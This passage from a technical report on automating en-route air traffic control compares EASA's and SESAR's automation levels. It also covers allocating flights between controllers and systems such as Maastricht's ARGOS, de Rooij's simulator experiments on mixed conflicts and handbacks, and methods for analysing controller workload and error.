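At level 2A, the division of tasks is fixed in advance, and the person can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At level 2B, the person and the system work from a shared picture of the situation and can reassign tasks as they go. EASA grades a system by the highest level it can reach and tells applicants to assume the higher level if in doubt. The grade helps determine how much evidence the agency expects.

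Issue 02 gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, which extends the guidance to Level 3, and invited comments until 12 August. Its announcement describes operations in which the person is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

A blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the draft in more detail. It says that a Level 3 system has full authority to make and carry out decisions. Under "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system imitates a human overseer. The post presents both as ways to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Because that article requires human oversight, people would presumably still have to set up the independent system and check its work. The independent system would also have to be able to detect errors that the Level 3 system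 missed.

Responsibility still needs to be settled separately from the draft. In its September conference paper, EASA still listed who remains responsible under advanced automation as one of the questions regulators might ask.

### One tool on every scale

A conflict-resolution tool could come in four versions. The first highlights IVB995 and DJK0905 as being in conflict. The second also ranks a few solutions, such as the five-degree turn and the 20-knot speed reduction, and the controller reads the chosen clearance over the radio. The third sends the turn unless the controller vetoes it, and the fourth acts alone. The grades below follow from the written definitions. They assume that the tool uses machine learning, because Issue 02 grades only tools that do.

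| Version | Four-stage model | 1998 decision scale | Master Plan | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows conflicts | Machine gathers and analyses | 1 | Below 1 | 1A |
| Ranks solutions | Machine also helps to decide | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1B |
| Acts unless vetoed | Machine does all four; controller can block the action | 6 | 3 | 2A, 2B or 3A |
| Acts alone | Machine does all four | 7 to 10 | 4, if a person supervises | 3A or 3B |

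The ranking version falls between two Master Plan levels because a short list is neither an overview of all the options nor a single best solution. The tool is harder to grade if it also has a button that sends the top solution by data link. The National Research Council allows such a button at levels 2 to 4, but its level 5, where the computer carries out a suggestion that the person approves, is almost the same. EASA allows for automatic action at Level 1 in one note, but elsewhere puts such action in Level 2A when it follows a human decision. Under EASA's rule for doubtful cases, the button would move the tool from 1B to 2A.

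The veto version is the hardest to place. It seems to fit 2A as long as the controller can cross-check every decision, which that level requires. No controller could do that at the 150 proposals an hour imagined earlier, so on a strict reading, heavy traffic would take the tool out of 2A even if the software stayed the same. Without a shared picture and flexible tasks it wouldn't fit 2B either, which leaves 3A. It is also doubtful that the controller has "full" authority here, as 2A describes it, because a machine that can send a clearance nobody has approved has some authority under EASA's definition.

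Level 2 means different things in the Master Plan and on EASA's scale. At the Master Plan's level 2, a person has the final say on each solution, which is closest to EASA's Level 1B. A reader who mistook the 2035 target for EASA's Level 2 would expect software to be issuing clearances by then.

The 1998 scale has four levels for the version that acts alone, and they differ mainly in what information the computer gives the controller. A controller needs this information to coordinate the flight with the next sector. Neither European scale distinguishes levels this way. EASA instead separates a system that a person can override from one that nobody supervises.

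The European scales also differ in how they rate a tool whose level of automation changes during the day. A tool might act alone in quiet traffic but be limited to giving advice when thunderstorms close the usual routes. Its Master Plan level would then drop from 4 to 2 or 1, but its EASA grade would stay at 3A.

Software can have a great deal of authority without having an EASA grade. Issue 02, for example, would not cover Hawk or Falcon unless some part of the agent used machine learning. The proposed Issue 03 adds symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge, but according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs with handwritten rules.

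A team can use the four stages to design the tool and the EASA grade to plan its approval, but it should also write down what the controller can see, stop and change.

### Vetoes, silence and changes of level

Two tools at the same level of automation can behave very differently, so the team has to decide how long a veto lasts, what happens if nobody responds, and who may change the level.

A veto period has to be long enough for the controller to notice the proposal, understand it and object, but a longer wait means the aircraft pass closer together. In the example, the aircraft will lose separation in a little under ten minutes. If we ignore the time DJK0905 takes to turn, the five-degree turn gives a closest distance of 7.9 miles if it happens at once, 7.4 after one minute and 5.4 after five. A 60-second veto period therefore reduces the closest distance by half a mile, which seems acceptable.

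Other ways of resolving the conflict may stop working sooner. Suppose the controller vetoes the turn because it leads towards a third aircraft, and wants to slow DJK0905 by 20 knots instead. Slowing it keeps the two aircraft 5 miles apart only if the lower speed takes effect within about 73 seconds of detection. If the controller uses all of a 20-second veto period, about 53 seconds remain to issue the instruction and get the aircraft to slow down. After a 60-second period, only about 13 seconds remain. Any buffer above the 5-mile minimum shortens both times.

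A longer veto period gives the controller more time to check the machine's choice, but the best alternative may no longer be available when the period ends. The software could show how long each option will remain available and set the veto period accordingly. If the software detects a conflict too late for a useful veto, the procedures should assign the decision to either the machine or the controller.

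The team must also decide what the automation does with a clearance when the controller doesn't respond. At level 5 of the 1998 scale it withholds the clearance, and at level 6 it sends it. Either can be unsafe if the controller is on the telephone, because a conflict can get worse while the clearance is withheld at level 5, and a bad clearance can reach the pilot at level 6.

With ten minutes available, a team could combine the two. If the controller didn't respond to the first prompt, the software would prompt both that controller and the planning controller. If neither responded, it would send the turn instruction only when the time left fell to a stated minimum. The software would decide most often when both controllers were busy, so the team should test the rule in heavy traffic.

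A pilot might not answer a data-link message, so the procedures should specify how long the software waits, whether it repeats the message and when the controller takes over by voice. The software may also stop working without the controller noticing, because a failed tool can look the same as one that has found no conflicts, as with the missing alert at Überlingen. The display therefore needs a separate sign that the tool is running.

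To describe changes in the level of automation, EASA distinguishes between an allocation scheme (all the tasks a system may ever have) and an allocation pattern (the tasks it has at a given moment). The scheme is fixed at both levels 2A and 2B. The pattern is set in advance at 2A but can change during operation at 2B. A task may belong to the person or the system, but not both at once.

The scheme for a sector might allow the software to handle conflicts between any two aircraft in level flight, while the pattern in use on a given night assigns it only conflicts above flight level 350. The provider could approve the scheme and let the controller choose a pattern within it. The software could request fewer tasks but should not be able to assign itself more.

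When the software requests to do less, it starts a handback, the return of a task or flight to the controller. In SESAR JU's description of the role, the level 4 system suggests this handback, but the description does not specify how long the controller has to accept or who separates the aircraft in the meantime. A workable rule is that the software keeps the task until a named controller accepts it, and alerts the supervisor if nobody accepts within a stated time. The software must therefore request the handback while it can still separate the aircraft safely.

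## Dividing the traffic by flight, area or situation

The arrangements so far divide the tasks on each flight between the controller and the machine. Under flight-based allocation, a provider can instead give the machine full control of some flights from when they enter the sector until they leave it, while the controller handles the rest. The machine detects conflicts, chooses clearances and sends them for those flights. A provider can also divide the traffic by area, giving the machine a block of airspace, or by situation, giving it a whole sector on a quiet night.

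### One authority for each flight

At Delft University of Technology, de Rooij (2025) tested dividing traffic by flight with professional controllers from Maastricht in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*. He argues that when a controller and a machine share tasks, they work in series. The machine proposes a clearance and the controller checks it, which can take as long as working out a clearance from scratch. If the machine handles whole flights, the two work in parallel and nobody has to approve each of its clearances.

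Flight-based allocation should also keep controllers in practice, because they still resolve conflicts involving the flights they control. When traffic fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, controllers reported losing proficiency and had to spend more time in the simulator.

Dividing traffic by flight has two drawbacks even if the machine's flights and the controller's don't interfere with each other. The easiest flights to hand to the machine are those that need little attention, so losing them may not reduce the controller's workload much. The machine must also do everything its flights need, so a provider can't begin with a tool that does only some of those tasks.

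### ARGOS at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre is developing a system on this principle, called ARGOS (ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System). In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, contrasts two routes to full automation. One is to automate more and more functions for all traffic. Maastricht chose the other, which is to automate everything in a narrow environment and then widen that environment.

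The project aims to automate the planning done before flights arrive, support the controller's decisions in complex traffic, and control basic traffic without the controller. A basic flight, such as an airliner cruising straight through, needs little attention, while a complex one may have to change level several times among other aircraft. About 80% of Maastricht's traffic is climbing or descending, according to EUROCONTROL's conference presentation *Bridging Research and Operations* (2023), so ARGOS would handle only a small share of the centre's traffic if it were limited to cruising flights.

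Maastricht plans three modes of operation, which de Rooij describes as follows.

| Mode | What ARGOS does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and sends approved plans by data link | Approves, rejects or asks for a new plan; instructs aircraft without data link |
| 2 | Plans and runs the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Runs the other flights and can take any flight back |
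| 3 | Plans and runs every flight, and alerts the controller if one goes outside its limits | Monitors when asked, or takes flights back and returns to mode 2 |

Only mode 2 divides the traffic by flight. Mode 1 is a form of task sharing and requires the same checking. Maastricht intends to build trust with mode 1 before moving beyond it.

ARGOS calculates trajectories from equations of motion and searches for a plan that meets a set of requirements. According to Hendrickx, the plan must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead. The required separation presumably grows to allow for errors in the prediction. If ARGOS applied the 8-mile requirement to the five-degree turn from the earlier example, it would reject the turn, which leaves only 7.9 miles.

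The remaining requirements are mostly rules of thumb. ARGOS should try to send each flight direct to its exit point, climb it as soon as possible and bring it down as late as possible. It should keep the flight inside the sector, put flights in sequence at the exit, and not keep changing its plan. A controller can understand rules like these and predict their results, which is a good reason to use them. But a rule that works for most flights can be wrong for a particular one. For example, a late descent saves fuel but keeps the aircraft at a level where it may block others.

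Machine learning plays a smaller part. Hendrickx describes models, trained before use, that estimate an aircraft's speed and rate of climb or descent from its type, its operator, the temperature and other data. The calculation uses these estimates, so an error in a model's estimate could still produce a bad clearance even though the choice follows written rules.

After sending a clearance by data link, ARGOS has to check whether the aircraft is following it. For a change of level, it can read the altitude selected on board, which the aircraft's transponder transmits. For a turn, it would use the predicted route, which the aircraft sends over a newer kind of data link. In 2024 only about 130 of Maastricht's 5,500 daily flights connected this way, and de Rooij gives a forecast of 800 for 2026. For most flights, the system would therefore have to wait for surveillance data to show the turn.

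EUROCONTROL gives night traffic as an example of when ARGOS might execute its solutions autonomously. With few aircraft there are few conflicts, and a controller who has to take over has less to learn. Automating night traffic also brings less benefit, since a centre needs most of its controllers by day. In the final stage de Rooij describes, controllers would no longer monitor the sector or be responsible for its traffic. Hendrickx expects liability to shift accordingly, from operators to organisations and manufacturers, and from negligence to product defects.

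By 2024 Maastricht had put two related aids into service. One colours the occupied levels in the menu where controllers enter clearances, and the other shows which combinations of level and heading will stay free of conflicts for eight minutes. Both leave the choice to the controller. De Rooij still described ARGOS as under development in May 2025, and Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automated controllers' decisions, so ARGOS was probably not controlling flights by then. Its exact status in October 2026 is unclear.

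### Mixed conflicts

The main drawback of flight-based allocation is the mixed conflict, in which the machine controls one aircraft and the controller the other. Each can move only its own aircraft and may not have information about the other's planned moves.

Mixed conflicts, between a flight run by the machine and one run by a controller, are common if the provider chooses the machine's flights without considering which flights will meet. If the machine runs a randomly chosen share *p* of a large number of flights, the chance that a given conflict is mixed is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that the machine runs both flights is *p*².

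| Machine's share of flights | Both flights run by machine | Mixed | Both flights run by controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

If the controller has to solve every mixed conflict, a machine that runs half the flights removes only a quarter of the conflicts. The controller has to solve the other three quarters but can instruct only half the aircraft. A provider that raises the machine's share gradually would also pass through the worst point, which is 50%.

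A better choice of flights can avoid much of this. For example, the machine might control three of the six flights in a sector. Dividing by area would give it the flights that enter the western half of the sector. Dividing by flow would give it the overflights, which cross the sector with little or no change of level. Dividing by interaction would assign flights that would conflict with each other to the same controller, whether human or machine.

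| Flight | Path (flight levels) | Half entered | Conflicts with | By area | By flow | By interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (IVB995) | Level at 360 | West | B | Machine | Machine | Controller |
| B (DJK0905) | Level at 360 | East | A and C | Controller | Machine | Controller |
| C | Climbs from 260 to 380 | West | B | Machine | Controller | Controller |
| D | Level at 340 | East | E | Controller | Machine | Machine |
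| E | Descends from 370 to 250 | East | D | Controller | Controller | Machine |
| F | Climbs from 250 to 350 | West | None | Machine | Controller | Machine |
| **Mixed conflicts** | | | | A–B, B–C | B–C, D–E | None |

Picking three flights at random would produce 1.8 mixed conflicts on average, so neither the area rule nor the flow rule does better than chance here. The interaction rule avoids all mixed conflicts, but the machine has to manage a descent through another aircraft's level, which is harder than handling three overflights.

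The interaction rule also works less well as traffic gets denser. If E came close to A as well, the first five flights would form a single chain. The provider could then give the machine only F, or keep the same division and accept a mixed conflict between A and E. The rule also depends on predicted paths. If F turns towards C to avoid a thunderstorm, it creates an unexpected mixed conflict.

### When controllers choose the flights

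In de Rooij's first simulation, six controllers each worked the same 95 minutes of traffic over the Netherlands and north-west Germany. There were 104 flights, with 15 to 30 in the airspace at once. Controllers could give any flight to the machine and take it back at any time. The machine separated its own flights by changing their flight levels, but it could not shorten a route. Controllers had to resolve any conflict between one of the machine's flights and one of their own.

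Coloured labels marked each flight as suggested for either the controller or the automation. Two controllers saw suggestions based on how far the flight had to climb or descend, and two saw suggestions based on sector. The other two saw suggestions to keep every flight or to hand every flight to the automation.

Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggestions. They kept flights for only 23% of the total flight time but issued 51% of the clearances, partly because they often took a flight back, gave it a shortcut and returned it to the machine. Of the transferred flights, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. The machine's share of flights was therefore a poor measure of how much work it had taken over, and the controllers' ratings of their own workload did not match that share either.

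Three of the six controllers rejected allocation by area outright, saying that the choice should depend on the situation, not geography. Two saw some use for it when one sector was much busier than the other, and one gave no opinion. The only controller who tried to follow the suggestions had been given a division by sector, and found it awkward to handle a lone flight in the machine's half.

All six controllers paid less attention to the machine's flights, which had blue labels, although they knew they were still responsible for them. One controller did not notice a conflict between one of these flights and one of the controller's own until the short-term alert sounded. The controller explained that the other aircraft had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft". It would therefore be hard to justify making controllers responsible for the machine's flights.

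The trial could not show which way of choosing flights is best, because at most two people saw each kind of suggestion and nobody had to follow it. It also had no wind or radio traffic. The controllers came to trust the machine during the session, but it never malfunctioned, so this is weak evidence that they would trust a system that sometimes failed.

### What makes one flight difficult

To assign easy flights to the machine automatically, a provider needs to measure how difficult each flight will be. Most existing measures rate a whole sector, so De Rooij asked 15 controllers, five from each of Maastricht's three sector groups, to judge single flights. Each controller saw 36 still pictures of real traffic with one flight added, marked the other aircraft that made the added flight harder to handle, and rated its complexity from 0 to 100.

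In De Rooij's results, the five controllers in a group agreed unanimously on 84 to 88% of the surrounding aircraft, but mostly on aircraft that none of them thought relevant. The groups made 2,268 judgements, each about one surrounding aircraft. At least one controller marked the aircraft as relevant in 408 of these, and all five did so in only 89.

A statistical model found 79 of those 89 from the geometry of the traffic. The most useful information was how close the two aircraft would come and whether their altitudes would overlap. A second model, built to predict the complexity ratings themselves, explained only 16% of their variation. Software can identify the clear cases of interaction quite well, but is much worse at predicting how hard a controller will find the flight.

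This favours a cautious algorithm. Leaving an easy flight with the controller makes the provider slightly less efficient, whereas the controller may have to intervene if the machine is given a flight that is too difficult. De Rooij did not establish how low a rating should be before the machine takes a flight. A technical fault had lost most of the controllers' answers about which flights they would be willing to hand over.

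### Flow against interaction

The last experiment directly compared two ways of choosing flights. Fourteen controllers licensed for the Brussels sectors worked the same 25 minutes of traffic once with each scheme, half starting with one and half with the other. The traffic included 88 flights, with up to 35 at once. This time the controllers could not change the allocation or take a flight back.

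Under the flow scheme, the machine controlled flights that changed level by less than 5,000 feet, as well as flights arriving at or departing from Amsterdam. For the interaction scheme, de Rooij simulated the flights in advance without intervention. With an eight-minute look-ahead, he looked for pairs that would come within 10 nautical miles of each other, and he kept interacting flights together where he could. Each scheme gave the machine about half of the flights.

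The machine could now shorten routes as well as change levels. It warned the controller of a mixed conflict up to eight minutes before separation would be lost, but the controller still had to solve it by moving their own aircraft.

| Result | Flow scheme | Interaction scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alerts, all controllers together | 8 | 0 |
| Level clearances issued per controller, on average | 33 | 41 |
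| Controllers who preferred the scheme (3 were indifferent) | 2 | 9 |
| Controllers who disliked the scheme "a great deal" | 5 | 0 |

The interaction scheme worked as intended. Controllers checked about 18 pairs in each run with the tool that measures how close two aircraft will pass, but significantly fewer of those pairs were mixed. Controllers also looked less at areas with many of the machine's flights.

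The alerts are weaker evidence than they look, because they arose mainly from the machine bringing Amsterdam arrivals down too late. Under an agreement with the neighbouring centre, those flights should reach flight level 250 ten miles before a point near the Dutch border, but the machine planned for them to reach it at the point itself. In the interaction scheme, controllers handled the Amsterdam flights, so this fault did not arise. A machine that followed the agreement might have avoided most of the alerts under either scheme.

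The effect on workload is also uncertain. Controllers reported a significantly lower workload with the interaction scheme only in the last five minutes, when they had 46% of the flights, compared with 63% under the flow scheme. Because of this difference, De Rooij excluded those minutes from most of his other comparisons. The total distance flown was almost the same under both schemes, at about 13,400 nautical miles per run. The remaining evidence for the interaction scheme is a clear preference among 14 controllers and fewer mixed conflicts, in one sample of traffic.

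### Who moves in a mixed conflict

Even a good allocation leaves some mixed conflicts, and the procedures have to specify whether the controller or the automation solves them. Otherwise each may wait for the other to act, or both may act and undo each other's solution, as the two crews' manoeuvres did at Überlingen.

De Rooij sets out several options for resolving a conflict between a controller's flight and one of the machine's. The controller can always move their own flight, as in his experiments, which is clear but sometimes inefficient. The machine can propose a solution for the controller to accept or veto, but this brings back the checking that flight-based allocation was supposed to remove. Or the machine can always move its own flight, which saves the controller work but rules out any solution that moves the other aircraft. Researchers studying how to divide flights among human controllers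 regardless of location have proposed moving the flight whose path would change least.

De Rooij recommends that the machine solve a conflict between its own flight and the controller's if its flight offers a straightforward solution, for example when that flight still has to descend and the controller's is already at its exit level. His participants also wanted to be able to "nudge" the machine into starting a descent early. A set of rules could combine these ideas, but the time limit is invented and would need testing.

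| Situation | Who moves |
|---|---|
| Only the machine's flight still has to change level | Machine, by adjusting its climb or descent |
| Only the controller's flight still has to change level | Controller, in the same way |
| Neither or both have to change level | Controller decides, and may tell the machine to move its flight |
| Less than four minutes remain before separation is lost | Controller, who takes over both flights |

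The last rule exists because ICAO advises against using data link for urgent instructions. A controller can give these by voice and hear the pilot's answer at once. A machine that communicates only by data link therefore has to act early, and the controller must be able to take over its flight, which participants in the last experiment could not do.

Under these rules, the controller handles both mixed conflicts in the flow scheme, because C is climbing and E is descending. The controller could stop C at level 350, 1,000 feet below B. But the machine also has to solve the conflict between A and B, and might do so by moving B down to 350, the level the controller was about to assign to C. Each party therefore needs to see what the other plans to do, as well as the clearances already sent. The display should show which party is solving a conflict, and the other should leave both aircraft alone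 until that party has finished or given up.

### Changing the division during a shift

A flight that is difficult to handle while it climbs may become easy once it levels off, and controllers in the first trial often gave flights to the machine at that point. The division can therefore change during a shift in response to the traffic, a controller's request or the controller's measured workload.

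A trigger based on traffic could use each flight's predicted difficulty to decide whether the controller or the machine handles it. To stop a flight from passing back and forth between them, the algorithm needs two thresholds. For example, it could give the machine a flight rated below 30 and return it to the controller only if the rating rises above 50. De Rooij suggests a minimum number of flights for the controller, to prevent boredom and loss of skill, and a limit on the total number of flights in the sector, in case several have problems at the same time.

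Letting the controller choose how to divide the traffic avoids most surprises. The FAA recommends automation that the user can adjust over automation fixed at one level, and de Rooij cites a 2024 study of 126 controllers that reached a similar conclusion. But choosing takes attention when the controller has the least to spare, and people tend to keep the interesting work even if the automation would do it better. One controller in the first trial gave the automation nearly all the traffic for an hour, then redirected flights by hand to "test" it. De Rooij thinks the controller may have been bored.

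A system that measures workload could adjust the automation without the controller requesting it. In an experiment with professional controllers, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019) changed the level of automation based on eye movements and brain activity, which they recorded with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). De Rooij reports that performance and satisfaction improved. The system reconsidered the level only every five minutes and had only two levels to choose from, so the level was often too high or too low. In five minutes, an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 40 nautical miles, and a conflict that was ten minutes away is only five minutes away. The European research project CODA has also worked on a digital assistant that adapts to the controller's mental state.

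These studies changed how much help the controller received. Using the same signal to move whole flights is riskier because it changes who is in charge of an aircraft. When workload rises, the system would take flights the controller may be separating, which could turn an ordinary conflict into a mixed one. When workload falls, it would return flights the controller hasn't been following. Pilots have the same problem, called mode confusion, with automation that changes its own mode.

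A provider could avoid most of these surprises by applying a change only to flights that have not yet entered the sector, so that neither the controller nor the system loses or gains an aircraft halfway through a plan. But if flights take 15 minutes to cross the sector, the change takes about 15 minutes to complete, which is too slow for a sudden peak. For peaks, the system could respond to a measured rise in workload by offering to take particular flights that do not conflict with the controller's others, and take them only once the controller agrees.

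## Analysing the job left to the controller

When a provider gives a task or a flight to the machine, the rest of the controller's job changes. The controller may have to check proposals, keep track of flights that the machine is instructing, or take a flight back at short notice. A design team can work out many of these changes on paper or with a computer model before it asks controllers to try the system in a simulator.

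| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive task analysis | Observations and interviews | The steps in a task and the information each one needs | Work that nobody does yet |
| Computational work model | A list of actions, with durations and who does each | Workload, interruptions and monitoring under each allocation | Misunderstandings and poor judgement |
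| SESAR human performance assessment | A description of the old and new ways of working | Claims about the people involved, with evidence or open issues | Problems the assessors did not think of |
| Hazard analysis of control loops (STPA) | A diagram of who instructs whom | Unsafe instructions and requirements to prevent them | How often each will happen |
| Human reliability assessment | A task, its conditions and error data | A probability of error | New tasks with no error data |
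| Handback time budget | Warning time, speeds and durations | Handbacks that cannot work | Whether controllers will meet the durations |

### How a controller finds and solves a conflict

The cognitive task analysis in the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) identifies the mental steps involved in controlling traffic and, from these, the points where a controller is vulnerable to error. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) presents flowcharts of two tasks for Maastricht, detecting and resolving conflicts. The researchers used earlier studies and watched two controllers at work for two hours each, asking about their thinking when traffic allowed.

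The detection chart deals with one pair of flights at a time. The controller first compares their levels. If the flights share a level, or one will pass through the other's, the controller checks whether their tracks converge. If the tracks converge, and only then, the controller compares speeds, which takes more effort, to judge whether the aircraft will meet. IVB995 and DJK0905 are at the same level on converging tracks and will pass within 2.8 miles, so the controller moves on to the resolution chart.

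The controller first decides whether to act at once. With ten minutes left, the controller may wait, since the wind or a clearance to another flight may remove the conflict. Busy controllers tend to act immediately so that they don't have to keep watching the pair. They look for a routine solution from memory, work out a new one only if none fits, and repeat this until they find one they can accept. En-route controllers rarely change speeds, because a cruising aircraft can fly only a little faster or slower, so the 20-knot reduction considered earlier may not be available.

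The charts also rate each step by whether it takes a practised skill, a familiar rule or fresh reasoning. *Function Allocation between Automation and Human Pilot for Airborne Separation Assurance* uses the same ratings to recommend how far to automate each function for pilots who keep their own aircraft separated from other traffic.

A chart like this can show a side effect of a proposed split. Controllers identify and solve most conflicts when a pilot first calls them on the radio. If the machine runs a flight by data link, the pilot doesn't call, so the controller loses the usual prompt to check that flight against the others. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that the system could add mixed conflicts to an on-screen list that planning controllers already use to flag possible conflicts for their colleagues.

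The Maastricht charts cover only the tactical controller. An allocation can move work to the planning controller or the supervisor, so a team needs charts for them as well. The research organisation MITRE has produced task-flow diagrams for several positions at US en-route centres, including supervisors and traffic managers.

### Why the steps were hard to time

If each step in the charts had a known duration, a team could add up the time a new allocation would take. De Rooij tried to measure these durations with ten Maastricht controllers, who wore eye trackers while looking at 45 still pictures of traffic. The pictures showed 15 situations three times each, rotated, mirrored or moved to other levels so that controllers wouldn't recognise them.

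Each picture began with two to four flights. The controller said whether any were in conflict and then cleared the flights to suitable levels. One or two more flights then appeared, representing machine-run flights that the controller had not noticed before. The controller could not instruct these new flights, but checked again for conflicts.

De Rooij expected pairs of flights that needed more steps of the chart to take longer, but found no clear effect. Experts take shortcuts and do several steps at once. In one picture, seven of the ten controllers never looked at a flight that was heading straight towards one of the new flights, one level away. Controllers also started solving conflicts while still detecting them, so he could not separate the two tasks. Some routes through the chart occurred in only one or two pairs, so the times reflected those particular pictures.

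The median time to judge the traffic was 1.7 seconds when one unfamiliar flight appeared and 3.4 seconds when two did, while the total number of flights made little difference. These times are probably too short to use in planning a real handback, because De Rooij used each controller's fastest attempt at each situation and the controllers had nothing else to do.

### Simulating the work without people

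Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh and colleagues developed Work Models that Compute, a simulation framework for comparing allocations before anyone builds the system. Johnson describes how it works in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck*. The modeller lists every action in the job and specifies its duration, its priority, which agent (human or machine) performs it and which agent is responsible for the result. The program repeatedly carries out the next action due and calculates when that action will be due again. A simulated person can do only a limited number of actions at once. If more are due, the program delays or interrupts those with the lowest priority.

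The model separates the work from the teamwork that is needed only because two agents share it. For example, a pilot has to enter a target speed when an autopilot controls the aircraft's speed, and that step is teamwork. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* covers eight issues that such a model can measure, four of which are especially relevant here.

**Workload** is the number of actions a person has to do, or the time they take. Removing a function may save less time than expected, because the person may still need some of its actions for something else. Suppose that detecting a conflict takes a controller 20 seconds, 12 of them spent looking at aircraft that the controller must also look at to choose a solution. A machine that takes over detection saves only 8 seconds. If reading its alert takes 10 seconds, the controller's workload rises. (These figures are invented.)

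**Coherence** is the share of functions that belong entirely to one agent. In one of Johnson's examples, 14 of 21 functions do (67%), and in another, 15 of 21 do (71%). The percentage depends on how the modeller divided the work into functions, so it is useful only for comparing allocations within the same model.

**Interruptions** occur when the machine diverts the controller's attention from a task, for example by presenting a proposal while the controller is listening to a readback.

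**Mismatches between authority and responsibility** occur when one agent performs a function and another is responsible for the outcome. Each mismatch creates monitoring work. In the concept that de Rooij and colleagues describe, controllers remain responsible for flights they have given to the machine. If, for illustration, the machine had ten flights and the controller looked at each for two seconds every minute, monitoring would take a third of the controller's time. Controllers tend to pay less attention to flights they are not controlling, so they may miss problems they are responsible for catching.

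Few studies have tested the method directly on a controller's job. Johnson's case study covers 144 combinations of allocation, scenario, pilot behaviour and workload limit, but the human in it is a pilot flying an arrival, and the air traffic controller is a script that issues clearances at set times. *A computational study of autonomy and authority in air traffic control* (Bhattacharyya and Pritchett, 2014) modelled five arriving aircraft and traced each agent's actions and the information the agents had to exchange.

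To compare splits in an en-route sector, a team would need to know how long the controller's actions take, which de Rooij found hard to measure. To plan staffing, the FAA uses a model that estimates how long controllers spend on en-route tasks. The Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* judged it better than earlier models because it allows for traffic complexity. But the model's estimates describe the existing job, so they would not cover new work such as checking a machine's proposals.

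### SESAR's human performance assessment

Projects in SESAR, the European air traffic management research programme, use a common four-step process to assess how a new concept affects the people who work with it. First, the project team describes the current and proposed ways of working and lists what changes for each person. Second, it selects the arguments that the concept must satisfy, notes possible problems and benefits, and plans how to gather evidence. Third, it carries out that plan through task analyses, workshops and later simulations, improving the concept as problems emerge. Finally, it brings the evidence together and decides whether the concept is ready for the next stage of development.

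There are four main arguments. The table applies them to the tool that sends a turn unless the controller vetoes it.

| Argument | Question for the veto tool | Evidence available before a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The role suits human abilities and limits | Can the controller check every proposal in heavy traffic? | Expected number of proposals multiplied by the time each check takes |
| The technical system supports the person's tasks | Can the controller see the nearby traffic before the veto period ends? | Task chart compared with the planned display |
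| The team's structure and communication support those tasks | Does the planning controller know which turns the tool has sent? | Walk-through with both controllers |
| The project has considered the transition, including training and staffing | Can controllers still solve a conflict after a veto? | Training plan and list of skills that controllers would use less |

The second argument also applies to less ambitious tools. The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023) analyses Victor5, a digital assistant that marks flights in green if it predicts that they will cross a sector without interfering with others. A flight can lose this status on the way, so the assessment should check that a controller who has stopped watching the flight will notice the change.

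The process makes it hard for a project to overlook training or teamwork entirely. But controllers saying in a workshop that they could handle a task is weak evidence that they can, and an argument may have no better evidence behind it until the first simulation.

### Unsafe instructions and human error

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that can arise even when every part of a system works as designed. At Überlingen, for example, part of the danger came from two conflicting instructions.

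The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who instructs whom and what feedback comes back. The analyst then considers four ways each instruction could be unsafe. For a handback, they might look like this.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The software reaches its limits but keeps the flight |
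| Given when it creates a hazard | The software returns a conflict it could have solved while the controller is dealing with an emergency |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software returns the flight when there is no longer time to turn it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software stops separating the flight before the controller accepts it, or goes on sending clearances afterwards |

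The last step is to look for causes and write requirements. For example, the software might keep control of a flight it should hand back because its position data are out of date, so it needs to detect old data. The SafeTeam Consortium notes that a data-link failure could force controllers back to older ways of working, and that emergencies on board could suddenly increase their workload. A team should consider both happening together, since the software may then return many flights when the controller is least able to handle them.

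STPA gives no probabilities. EUROCONTROL researchers adapted an older method, HEART, to develop Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA), which estimates the probability of controller error. The analyst chooses the type of task that best matches the controller's, takes its basic probability of error, and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes an error more likely. Each factor is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *p*, where *m* is the condition's greatest possible effect and *p* is the analyst's judgement of how strongly it applies, from 0 to 1.

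Suppose the basic probability of failing to solve a returned conflict is 0.01, and time pressure can multiply it by up to 10. If the analyst sets *p* at 0.4, the result is

0.01 × (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.046

With 100 such handbacks a year, the provider should expect four or five failures, compared with one if there were no time pressure. These figures are invented, and a real estimate would have a wide margin of error. Data from controllers who were already following the traffic are weak evidence of how a controller would perform after watching a machine for an hour. The method is more reliable for comparing two allocations than for showing that either is safe enough.

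### A time budget for handing back a conflict

The short-term alert at Maastricht sounds two minutes before a loss of separation. Suppose the machine hands a conflict back to the controller at that moment, with two aircraft flying head-on at the same level, each at 480 knots. They are 37 nautical miles apart and closing at 16 nautical miles a minute. Such head-on conflicts should be rare, because controllers normally assign different levels to opposite directions, but they can happen when an aircraft climbs or descends.

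The controller turns one aircraft by 30 degrees. Assume that it turns at one degree a second, that both aircraft keep their speed and that there is no wind. If the turn begins *t* minutes after the alert, the closest distance in nautical miles is

(33 − 16*t*) × sin 15°

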